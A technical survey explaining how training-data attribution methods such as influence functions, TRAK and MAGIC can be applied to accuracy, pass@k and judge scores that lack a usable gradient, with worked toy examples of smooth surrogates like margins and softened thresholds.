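# Training-data attribution for accuracy, judge scores, rewards and other metrics without a usable gradient

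## What attribution computes, and why accuracy gives it nothing to work with

Training-data attribution estimates how a trained model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. People use it to trace an odd output to its source, to find mislabelled or harmful data, and to decide what to train on next. The underlying question is counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if this example had been left out of training? *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this question from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Someone who judges models by a benchmark will want to know what the model's accuracy would have been without certain examples.

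*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$, which is 1 for an ordinary example and 0 for one left out. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ turns the weights into model parameters $\theta$. A measurement function $\phi$ turns the parameters into a single number, such as the model's loss on one test question (the loss is the quantity that training reduces, usually minus the log-probability of the right answer). Together they define $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$, which maps the choice of data to that number. Attribution is the attempt to predict $f(w)$ for new weights without running $\mathcal{A}$ again.

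Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect directly. It sets that example's weight to zero, trains again, evaluates $\phi$ on the new model and subtracts the old value. This takes one training run per example, which rules it out for large models. Two runs on identical data can also produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore ask how this particular model would have changed, given the same starting parameters and data order, rather than how a fresh model would change on average. The choice matters in practice. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic and ranked blocks of training text by their effect. The rankings predicted retraining well within one run, but rankings of the same blocks from runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers correlated at 0.09 or less.

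### The influence function

Influence functions, still among the most widely studied attribution methods according to *Under the Influence* (2026), replace the second training run with calculus. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves a little, and at its new position the gradient of the reweighted loss must again be zero. Expanding that condition to first order around $\hat\theta$ and solving for the movement gives

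$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule carries the movement over to the measurement:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing an example means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the measurement is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

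The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss is small if the model already fits the example well and large if the example is an outlier. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move in response. They move little in directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves steeply, and much further where it is flat. Koh and Liang tested whether this factor is needed on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful. The gradient of the measurement, on the left, describes how the measurement changes as the parameters move. If this gradient is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other two factors.

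The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has fully minimised it. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, but Koh and Liang found that the estimate still tracked actual changes in test loss on a small convolutional network that had not converged. After they added a damping term to the Hessian, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86.

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, so in practice it has to be approximated. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the approximations now used for language models. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer through the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses another such approximation and also applies random projection, multiplying each gradient by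 a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. The method that needs the least computation treats the Hessian as the identity matrix. This leaves plain gradient similarity, the dot product of the measurement's gradient with the training example's. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes its record as mixed. *LESS* (2024) adds up these similarities over the training steps that used the example.

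Other methods drop the assumption of a minimum and differentiate through the training run itself. For plain stochastic gradient descent, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the effect of leaving example $z$ out of the update at step $s$ as approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s),$$

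with learning rates $\eta_t$, per-step Hessians $H_t$ and final parameters $\theta_T$. (They write it for a validation loss in the place of $\phi$.) The product in the middle tracks how each later step amplifies or damps the original nudge. MAGIC computes the derivative of the final measurement with respect to every data weight exactly, by going backwards through all the steps. Long runs can defeat it: over 30,518 steps, Lee and colleagues saw the running gradient grow until 44.7% of their block scores overflowed, and they fell back on windows of about a hundred steps.

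To compare such methods, Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one trains a separate model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over test examples, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means chance. A few hundred models are usually enough. Current methods span most of that range. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a fine-tuned GPT-2 from 0.18 for the most compressed method to 0.98 for MAGIC. The experimenter chooses which output to measure, normally a loss, and a high LDS for the loss does not show whether the same ranking would predict accuracy.

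### Accuracy is a step function

Both formulas above begin with $\nabla_\theta\phi$, and so does every approximation to them. Kowal and colleagues' definitions require the behaviour under study to be a differentiable function of the parameters. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), which develops the theory for removing many examples at once, assumes three derivatives.

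Accuracy has no useful gradient. On a question with two options, A and B, of which A is correct, the model computes scores $s_A(\theta)$ and $s_B(\theta)$ and picks the option with the higher score. Accuracy is 1 when the margin $m = s_A - s_B$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. A small change to the parameters moves both scores, but the answer stays the same unless $m$ changes sign. The slope of accuracy is therefore zero on either side of $m = 0$, and at $m = 0$ accuracy jumps and has no derivative. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) rules out training on such a loss for the same reason, since gradient descent would stay where it started.

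A toy case shows how this affects attribution. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, equal to the margin, and training fits it to five target values $y$ (2.0, 0.3, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.5) with the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The best fit is their mean, 0.2, so the model answers A, which is correct. At this fit, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient of each example's loss is $0.2 - y$.

| Target removed | Margin after retraining | True change in accuracy | Predicted change in accuracy | Predicted change in margin |
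|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| −0.3 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| −0.5 (either one) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | +0.14 |

Removing the training example at 2.0 changes the model's answer to B, which is wrong. The influence function for accuracy still scores that example at zero, like the other four. The same formula applied to the margin predicts a fall of 0.36. The true fall is 0.45, so the estimate is slightly low, but it identifies the right example and correctly predicts that the margin changes sign.

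The zero derivative is correct, because an infinitesimal change in an example's weight doesn't change the answer. The error comes from extrapolating from that infinitesimal change to the removal of a whole example, so a better attribution method doesn't help. MAGIC would compute the derivative of accuracy exactly and return exact zeros. Adding test questions doesn't help either, because accuracy over 1,000 questions changes in steps of 0.001 and is flat between them. The LDS can't be computed for an all-zero attribution, which predicts the same output for every subset, because a rank correlation with a constant is undefined.

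Researchers tend to report one quantity and attribute another. Lee and colleagues score their models by exact match on 200 held-out arithmetic problems but compute attributions for the loss on the correct output. In short windows before, during and after their smaller model acquired the skill, those attributions predicted the effect of retraining on the loss with an LDS between 0.61 and 0.93. Before its main rise, exact match changed by only a handful of problems.

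### Three obstacles

The two-option question isolates one reason a metric can lack a usable gradient, which is that the model makes a discrete choice. Exact match on generated text involves the same kind of choice at every token if the model always emits its most probable next token. This is the mildest case because the choice is based on the model's scores and probabilities, which are smooth, and anyone who has the weights can differentiate them.

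A scorer outside the model is harder to handle. Unit tests report pass or fail, a human reader gives a mark, and a model judge behind a commercial interface returns a number without access to its workings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* that data selection usually relies on next-token loss as a proxy, but that lowering this loss is a different goal from raising, say, the pass rate of generated code. Having the judge's weights would not fully solve the problem, because the judge reads discrete tokens. The chain of derivatives from its score back to the parameters of the model being scored breaks where that model picks its tokens.

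The last obstacle is an environment whose workings nobody can write down. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Training minimises the copying error, but the robot's owner cares about the expected return, here an average over attempts that count +1 for success and −1 for failure. That average depends on how objects slide, tip and collide after each action. Its gradient is generally not zero, because the probabilities the robot's policy assigns to actions vary smoothly with the parameters, and so does the chance of success. But backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, needs a known differentiable formula from parameters to result, and here nobody can write down the part that describes the physical world. A judge's average score over randomly sampled answers also has a derivative that backpropagation can't compute.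 By contrast, the derivative of accuracy can be computed when the model always picks its top option, but it is useless.

A single metric can have all of these problems. For example, a coding agent picks discrete tokens and acts on a computer system whose responses come from outside the model, and then a test suite scores the result.

### Three ways out

One can apply the attribution method, unchanged, to a surrogate, a smooth function that should move with the metric, such as the margin in the toy example or the log-probability of the correct answer. Koh and Liang did this early on with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, whose kink spoils the second derivatives that the influence function needs. Influence computed directly on the hinge badly overestimated the effect of removing examples, but influence computed on a slightly rounded version correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the original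 loss. This is only a limited precedent for accuracy, because the hinge already has a slope over much of its range and needs smoothing only at one corner. Accuracy has no slope anywhere, so its surrogate must supply all the gradient information.

Sampling makes it possible to estimate a gradient without replacing the metric. If the model answers at random according to its own probabilities, its expected score is smooth even when each individual score is 0 or 1. *EXACT* (2022) uses this to train image classifiers on expected accuracy. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that differentiating each sampled score and averaging the results does not give the correct gradient for step functions. The score-function estimator instead weights the gradient of each sampled output's log-probability by that output's score. It needs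 only the scores themselves, so the scorer may be discontinuous and the environment unknown. Wang and colleagues, Agia and colleagues, and Quirke and colleagues all use this approach, which makes their estimates noisy.

Retraining doesn't require the metric's gradient. One trains models on many random subsets of the data, records the metric for each model, and fits a linear model that predicts the metric from which examples were present. This works even when the metric is a step function or a black box, because the procedure uses only its final value. Park and colleagues treat this kind of estimate as an oracle for judging methods that need less compute, and estimate that an accurate score for every example requires training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

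## Stating the metric exactly before attributing it

Whether a metric has a usable gradient often depends on details that a results table leaves out. An accuracy of 62% may describe the answers a model gives when it always takes its most probable token, or an average over answers drawn at random. It may describe one trained model or the typical outcome of a training recipe. Most such scores are special cases of

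$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} g\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,s(x,y)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad \theta=\mathcal{A}(w,\xi).$$

As before, $w$ holds the data weights and $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm. The random seed and data order are $\xi$, the questions are $Q$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ with $y$. The scorer $s$ may be an answer key or a judge, and $g$ is an optional transformation. Smoothness can come from the two expectations, over answers and over training runs, but many evaluations use neither.

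### Greedy and sampled answers

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so each question gets one answer and one score. This is the step function of the previous section. Sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, usually after dividing the underlying scores by a temperature $\tau$. The expected accuracy on a question is then

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(x,y).$$

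This varies smoothly with the parameters, because the probabilities do.

In the earlier toy case, a model choosing between two options had a margin of 0.2 in favour of the right one, and removing the training example at 2.0 changed the margin to −0.25. If the model samples its answer at temperature $\tau$, it answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$, where $m$ is the margin. The influence function can then predict the change in accuracy, and the results depend heavily on the temperature.

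| Decoding | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, τ = 1 | 0.550 | 0.438 | −0.112 | −0.089 |
| Sampled, τ = 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.223 | −0.508 | −0.354 |
| Sampled, τ = 0.05 | 0.982 | 0.007 | −0.975 | −0.127 |
| Sampled, τ = 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −0.001 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A derivative exists at every positive temperature, but at 0.02 it is nearly as uninformative as it is under greedy decoding. For the estimate to be good, the curve has to slope over the whole distance that the data change moves the model. This is true at temperature 1, but the estimate there describes an 11-point fall, whereas a user who gets greedy answers sees a right answer become a wrong one.

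When users see greedy answers, sampled accuracy can mislead because it also gives credit for confidence. On a two-option question, training data that raise the chance of the right answer from 60% to 95% add 35 points to sampled accuracy but leave the greedy answer unchanged. Data that raise it from 45% to 55% add only 10 points, although they correct the greedy answer. Doubling all of the toy model's scores raises its sampled accuracy at temperature 1 from 55% to 60% without changing any greedy answer. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which varies a penalty on the spread of the model's output distribution, reports greedy accuracy in its main results partly because, at a fixed sampling temperature, a better model is hard to tell from one that is merely sharper.

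The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy depends on the model. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found greedy accuracy about 3 points above sampled accuracy (0.646 against 0.615), and both rose 3.3 points over training. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found average greedy and sampled accuracy within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math but 12 to 18 points apart for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which repeats itself endlessly under greedy decoding. Attributing that model's greedy accuracy would partly mean attributing its tendency to loop. Neither paper tested whether the same training examples matter under both kinds of decoding, and similar averages don't guarantee that they do. If the deployed system decodes greedily, sampled accuracy is a surrogate, and the ranking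 of training examples it produces needs to be tested by retraining and measuring greedy accuracy.

### Averaging over training runs

The other expectation is over seeds and data order. Suppose that in the toy case these shift the final margin randomly around the fitted value, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each trained model is still either right or wrong, but the probability that a newly trained model is right varies smoothly as the weight of the example at 2.0 is reduced. It is about 75% with the example at full weight and 20% without it. The first-order approximation predicts that removing the example lowers this probability by 38 percentage points, while the true fall is 55.

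*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this average part of the definition. It treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over models, and defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of a measurement when training with and without that example. The difference can be in the mean, in the variance, or in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These three measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, removing one point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. For a right-or-wrong score on one question, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the change in the mean is enough. For accuracy over a benchmark it may not be, because an example can make accuracy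 vary more between runs without changing its average.

The definition needs no gradient of the metric, but the fast estimator does. For each trained model, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compute how the parameters would shift without the example, then multiply the shift by the gradient of the measurement. If the measurement is a step function, this product is zero for every run, so its average is zero too, even though the average measurement has a slope. Ilyas and Engstrom note that near-perfect attributions for single models can be averaged over seeds to describe the training recipe. For accuracy, that works only if each attribution predicts the jump and not just the derivative. Scoring the shifted parameters directly would detect the changed answer in the toy case, but for a real model it takes one evaluation per training example per run.

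There is also a formula for the slope that never differentiates the metric. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i \beta_i \ell_i(\theta))$ times a prior, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\beta_i$ its weight. The weight appears only in the exponent, so differentiating brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, and the normalising constant subtracts the mean:

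$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta)]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\phi(\theta)\big).$$

The measurement $\phi$ needs only to be evaluated. If it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the chance of a right answer, the covariance formula becomes

$$q(1-q)\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid\text{wrong}]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid\text{right}]\big).$$

An example helps if the parameter settings that answer correctly also tend to fit that example better. Kreer and colleagues use losses as measurements, so their results don't show how well this works for accuracy. They sample parameters by running noisy training steps near the finished model, with a pull back towards it. The strength of the pull and the noise level help define the distribution of these samples, which may differ from that of retrained models.

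The spread between seeds is large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with only the seed changed, decoded greedily, and found that variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* reports a spread between seeds of 0.4 to 1.0 points under sampling and 2.7 to 9.6 points under greedy decoding. Removing one example from a large dataset will usually change accuracy by far less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accordingly think that influence functions are sound, and that they have predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly because too few runs were used. In a poster on the same work, Mlodozeniec and Reid report that distributional influence worked better for pruning vision transformers' training data than fixing all randomness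 did.

The metric's average over training runs is the right target for choosing data for the next model. When tracing a fault in a model already in use, the target is the metric for that model's single run, which has to be made smooth using sampled answers or a surrogate.

### Pass@k and the weight of each question

The transformation $g$ decides which questions count. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independently sampled answers is right, a common measure where a program can check each attempt. For a question with success probability $p$,

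$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp}=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The derivative is the weight on the question's own gradient. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains it as $k$ times the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, since an extra right answer changes the pass@$k$ result only when every other attempt is wrong. In plain accuracy, every question has weight 1. In pass@10, the weight is 8.34 at $p=0.02$ and 0.02 at $p=0.5$, a ratio of more than 400, and it drops below 1 once $p$ exceeds about 0.23.

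Choosing pass@10 over plain accuracy can reverse a ranking of training examples. Suppose one example raises the model's success rate on a hard question from 2% to 4%, and another raises it on an easier question from 50% to 60%. By plain accuracy, the second example has five times the effect of the first. By pass@10, the first adds about 15 points, from 18.3% to 33.5%, and the second adds less than a tenth of a point, because ten attempts at a 50% success rate almost never all fail.

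On any single question, pass@1 (plain sampled accuracy) and pass@k rank training examples identically to first order, because their gradients differ only by a positive factor. The rankings can differ when the gradients are averaged over many questions. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that the averaged gradients can even point in opposing directions if improving on the hard questions that pass@k favours makes the model worse at the rest. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, directly on pass@8. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points while pass@1 fell by 2.40. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.03 at the start and −0.25 at the end. Because the gradients are nearly perpendicular, attributions for the two metrics would probably have little in common, and by the end of training the examples that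 most help one would tend to hurt the other.

### Judge scores

A judge that marks answers from 1 to 9 supports at least three metrics: the mean mark, the share of answers at or above a threshold, and the mean expected mark, which weights each possible mark by the probability the judge assigns to it. With a threshold of 7, training data that raise every answer from 2 to 5 add three points to the mean mark but don't change the pass rate. Data that raise half the answers from 6 to 7 add half a point to the mean and 50 percentage points to the pass rate. A threshold suits cases where only crossing it matters, such as whether a response is harmful, but it discards all other differences between marks.

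The expected mark keeps more of the judge's information than the single most likely mark. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that it agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 settings. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the most likely marks tied on 35% of answer pairs, and the expected mark was 69% accurate on those pairs. Asking the judge to reason before marking narrowed its distribution and left less to gain from using the expected mark. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the distribution usually beats taking one mark, but that the best range of marks depends on the judge and the dataset. The expected mark still jumps when a greedy answer changes to different text, but if answers are sampled, the expectations of all three metrics are smooth.

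Attributing a judge's score traces whatever the judge rewards, including its errors. Quirke and colleagues describe a general recipe in which a judge scores rollouts (sampled outputs of the model) for how strongly they show a behaviour, and those scores become the quantity to attribute. Others have used this recipe to study emergent misalignment. Suppose the judge's score is quality plus $b$ times length. Because influence is linear in the measurement, each training example's attribution score is its influence on quality plus $b$ times its influence on length, so data that teach long-windedness will rank as data that teach quality. Judge errors distort the ranking only when they depend on something that training data can change. If a judge marks everything half a point too low, the ranking is unaffected because the constant cancels in every comparison.

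Recent measurements of judges' preference for longer answers conflict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found correlations below 0.011 between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges preferred expanded answers (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude preferred shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Differences in test design probably explain part of the conflict. Norman and colleagues correlated length with verdicts across existing answers, which also differ in quality, while *Judging the Judges* compared answers with expanded versions. The latter comparison is closer to the concern here, and its mixed results are a reason to test the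 particular judge being used. One can also attribute length itself, using the same rollouts, and check whether the rankings for length and judge score share their top examples.

Scoring the same outputs again is the easiest check, but it detects only noise. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability above 0.95 but favoured one position in a pair by more than 10 percentage points. A second judge from another model family can expose errors peculiar to the first, but it will miss the errors they share. There may be many of these. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that the prompts that swayed language-model judges also tended to sway typed decision models, another class of judge, with a correlation of 0.95.

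The best check on a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of the actual outputs, correcting for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa makes this correction. If the judge matches the human labels on a share $p_o$ of the outputs, and chance alone would produce a match on a share $p_e$, then $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$. On MT-Bench, a standard set of human comparisons, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Public benchmark results are a poor substitute for labels on the actual outputs, because a judge's ranking can change greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness.

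### What to write down first

An attribution target is completely specified when another person could compute it, before and after a change to the data, without asking for more information. The specification includes the prompts and their weights, the decoding settings (greedy or sampled, temperature, any cut-off on unlikely tokens, maximum length and number of samples), and the scorer. The scorer includes the judge's version and instructions, or the rule that extracts an answer from the text, and any threshold. A threshold chosen after seeing the attributions can be tuned to favour them.

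The change to the training data needs to be stated as exactly as the metric. The unit changed may be a single example, a document or a whole source. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats all examples from one original source as a single unit, because in reinforcement learning the effect of one example depends heavily on the rest of the data. Larger units also tend to have effects that are easier to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Whether the data is removed or reweighted matters too, because an influence function estimates the effect of a small change in weight and only extrapolates to full removal. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines don't respond smoothly enough to the data weights for this to work, so doubling a small change in weight may have far from double the effect.

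The last entry in the specification is the model the change applies to. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish people who can rerun training, those who have saved checkpoints, and those who have only the finished model. Someone with only the finished model can't measure what an example contributed during training, but can measure how sensitive the model is to it now by training further with and without the example and averaging the difference in the metric over several data orders. For example, the metric might be the share of temperature-0.7 answers to a fixed set of 400 prompts that a named judge marks 7 or higher. The specification would then be that share after one further epoch without a given source, minus the share after one further epoch on all the data, with both averaged over five data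 orders.

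## Choosing a smooth surrogate for accuracy, exact match or task success

For a question with one short correct answer, the common surrogates all depend on $p$, the probability the model gives to that answer. When averaged over a benchmark, different surrogates can still identify different training data as helpful, because each weights the questions differently.

### The same direction with different weights

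The default surrogate is the log-loss of the reference answer (the one in the answer key), $\ell=-\log p$, which training code already computes. The alternatives are $p$ itself and the log-odds $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which set the right answer against all the wrong ones together. On a two-option question the log-odds equal the margin from the earlier toy case. The gradients are

$$\nabla(-\ell)=\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla f=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

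Log-loss gives more weight to questions whose right answer the model finds unlikely. Apart from its sign, its gradient is the gradient of $p$, the probability the model gives the right answer, divided by $p$. This division multiplies a question's weight by 50 when $p$ is 2% and barely changes it when $p$ is 98%.

The table gives the factor by which each surrogate multiplies the log-odds gradient. Its last row is a softened threshold, $\sigma(f/\tau)$ with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which replaces the jump in accuracy with a steep slope of width $\tau$.

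| Surrogate | Weight on $\nabla f$ | at p = 0.02 | at p = 0.48 | at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log-probability (minus log-loss) | $1-p$ | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Softened threshold, τ = 0.2 | $\sigma(1-\sigma)/\tau$ | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

For a single two-option question, the choice of surrogate does not change the first-order ranking. As with pass@1 and pass@k, the per-question weights matter only in an average over several questions.

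Suppose a benchmark has two questions with two options each. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 on the first and 0.48 on the second, so it gets both wrong under greedy decoding. Data set A raises the log-odds of the right answer by 1 on the first question, and data set B raises them by 0.2 on the second.

| Measured change | Data A | Data B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-loss | 0.97 | 0.10 | A |
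| Rise in log-odds | 1.00 | 0.20 | A |
| Rise in probability | 0.033 | 0.050 | B |
| Rise in softened threshold, τ = 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.244 | B |
| Greedy answers corrected | 0 | 1 | B |

Log-loss ranks A first by a factor of almost ten, although only B corrects an answer. Probability and the softened threshold both rank B first. A did make the correct answer to its question 2.6 times as likely, and if effects are additive, four times as much data like A would correct that question too. This could reasonably matter to someone planning a large purchase of data, but a log-loss average is the wrong measure for finding which existing examples account for today's accuracy.

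The log-odds also rank A first, but only because the table compares raw changes. The log-odds of the individual questions identify B as the right data set. A's question moves from −3.89 to −2.89, so its answer is still wrong, while B's moves from −0.08 to 0.12, so its answer becomes right. One can therefore attribute each question's log-odds separately, add the predicted change to the current value, and count the sign changes. This requires one measurement gradient per question instead of one for the whole benchmark, but it captures the jump that the derivative of accuracy misses, provided the predicted changes are accurate near zero.

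With more than two options, the log-odds of the correct answer no longer change sign where accuracy does. If the model assigns probability 0.40 to the right answer and 0.35 and 0.25 to two wrong ones, greedy decoding is correct, but the log-odds are −0.41. The margin over the best wrong answer, $s_{\text{correct}}-\max_{j}s_j$ with $j$ running over the wrong options, is 0.13 and has the right sign. Its gradient raises the correct score and lowers only the highest wrong score. The log-odds gradient lowers every wrong score in proportion to its probability, which makes it smoother when the top two wrong answers have similar scores.

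### How steep to make a softened threshold

Researchers have for years used smooth approximations of hard thresholds to train models directly on metrics without a usable gradient. *sigmoidF1* (2021) does this for F1, which combines precision and recall and depends on counts of true and false positives. It replaces each count with a sum of sigmoids. A straight line is unbounded, and the paper notes that using one instead tends to produce divergent gradients.

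The width $\tau$ is hard to choose. On two options, the softened threshold equals sampled accuracy at temperature $\tau$, so a very small $\tau$ again leaves almost no gradient. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a softened ranking metric. A question's weight falls below a tenth of its peak once its margin is more than about $3.6\tau$ from zero. At $\tau=0.2$, only questions on which the model gives the right answer a probability between roughly 33% and 67% stay above that level. If the model is confident about most questions in a benchmark, rightly or wrongly, a few borderline ones would determine the ranking.

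A sensible starting value for $\tau$ is the typical amount that the planned data change shifts a margin, which you can estimate by retraining a few models. A much larger value makes the sigmoid nearly linear, so the surrogate becomes roughly an average of margins and again gives credit for changes that don't correct any wrong answers.

### How the margin became the standard choice

In their hinge-loss experiment, Koh and Liang replaced the hinge with

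$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s,t)=t\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. The correlation with actual changes, 0.95 at $t=0.001$, was still 0.91 at $t=0.1$. The raw hinge failed because it consists of two straight lines. Its second derivative carries no information about how close an example lies to the corner, so the Hessian misses most of the resistance that the other examples would offer.

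That failure lies in the training loss. The classifier got the reported experiment's test image wrong, and the hinge has the same slope for that image with or without smoothing, so all of the improvement must have come from the training side of the formula. The experiment therefore supports smoothing a training loss, but it doesn't test a surrogate for the measurement.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Datamodels*, where they chose the margin for a different reason. They fitted a linear regression to the outputs of hundreds of thousands of retrained image classifiers, so they could have predicted correctness itself. They decided against it because correctness discards the model's confidence and ordinary linear regression handles yes-or-no outcomes poorly. Also, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, over 30% of the test images were classified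 correctly by every model or by none, so their correctness had no variation to fit.

To choose among the continuous outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one fixed subset and checked, for each test image, whether the output was roughly normally distributed across the models, as linear regression ideally assumes. Probability, log-loss and correctness failed the check for almost every image, while the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring wrong class passed. They call the check a heuristic and say that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work.

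Using the margin did lead them to training images that affect whether a test image is misclassified. For each of 300 test images, they removed growing numbers of the training images with the largest estimated effect on its margin, retrained, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin down to zero. Removing that many caused a misclassification for 67% of the test images, and removing 20% more raised this to 92%. About half of the test images required removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images. Ranking by margin can therefore find the training examples that a correct prediction depends on, at least when the estimate comes from such a large number of retrained models.

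Park and colleagues brought the same idea to gradient methods with TRAK, which uses the log-odds, $f$. The cross-entropy loss of any classifier can be written as $\log(1+e^{-f})$. If $f$ is roughly linear in the parameters, training becomes logistic regression, which has a long-established and accurate leave-one-out formula. Linear datamodels also approximate the log-odds well, in theory and in practice. Park and colleagues warn that using the loss itself as the output would mean linearising too much, because the loss curves strongly as a function of $f$.

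A confidently correct answer shows the effect of that curve. Suppose the model assigns the right answer a probability of 98%, and removing a group of examples would lower its log-odds by 5. The probability would fall to 25%, and the log-loss would rise by 1.37. A first-order estimate made on the log-loss multiplies 5 by the weight $1-p=0.02$ and predicts a rise of only 0.10. An estimate made on the log-odds predicts a fall from 3.89 to −1.11, and so a wrong answer. Log-loss is therefore a poor choice for finding the data behind a model's confident correct answers, even though it works well for some of its failures.

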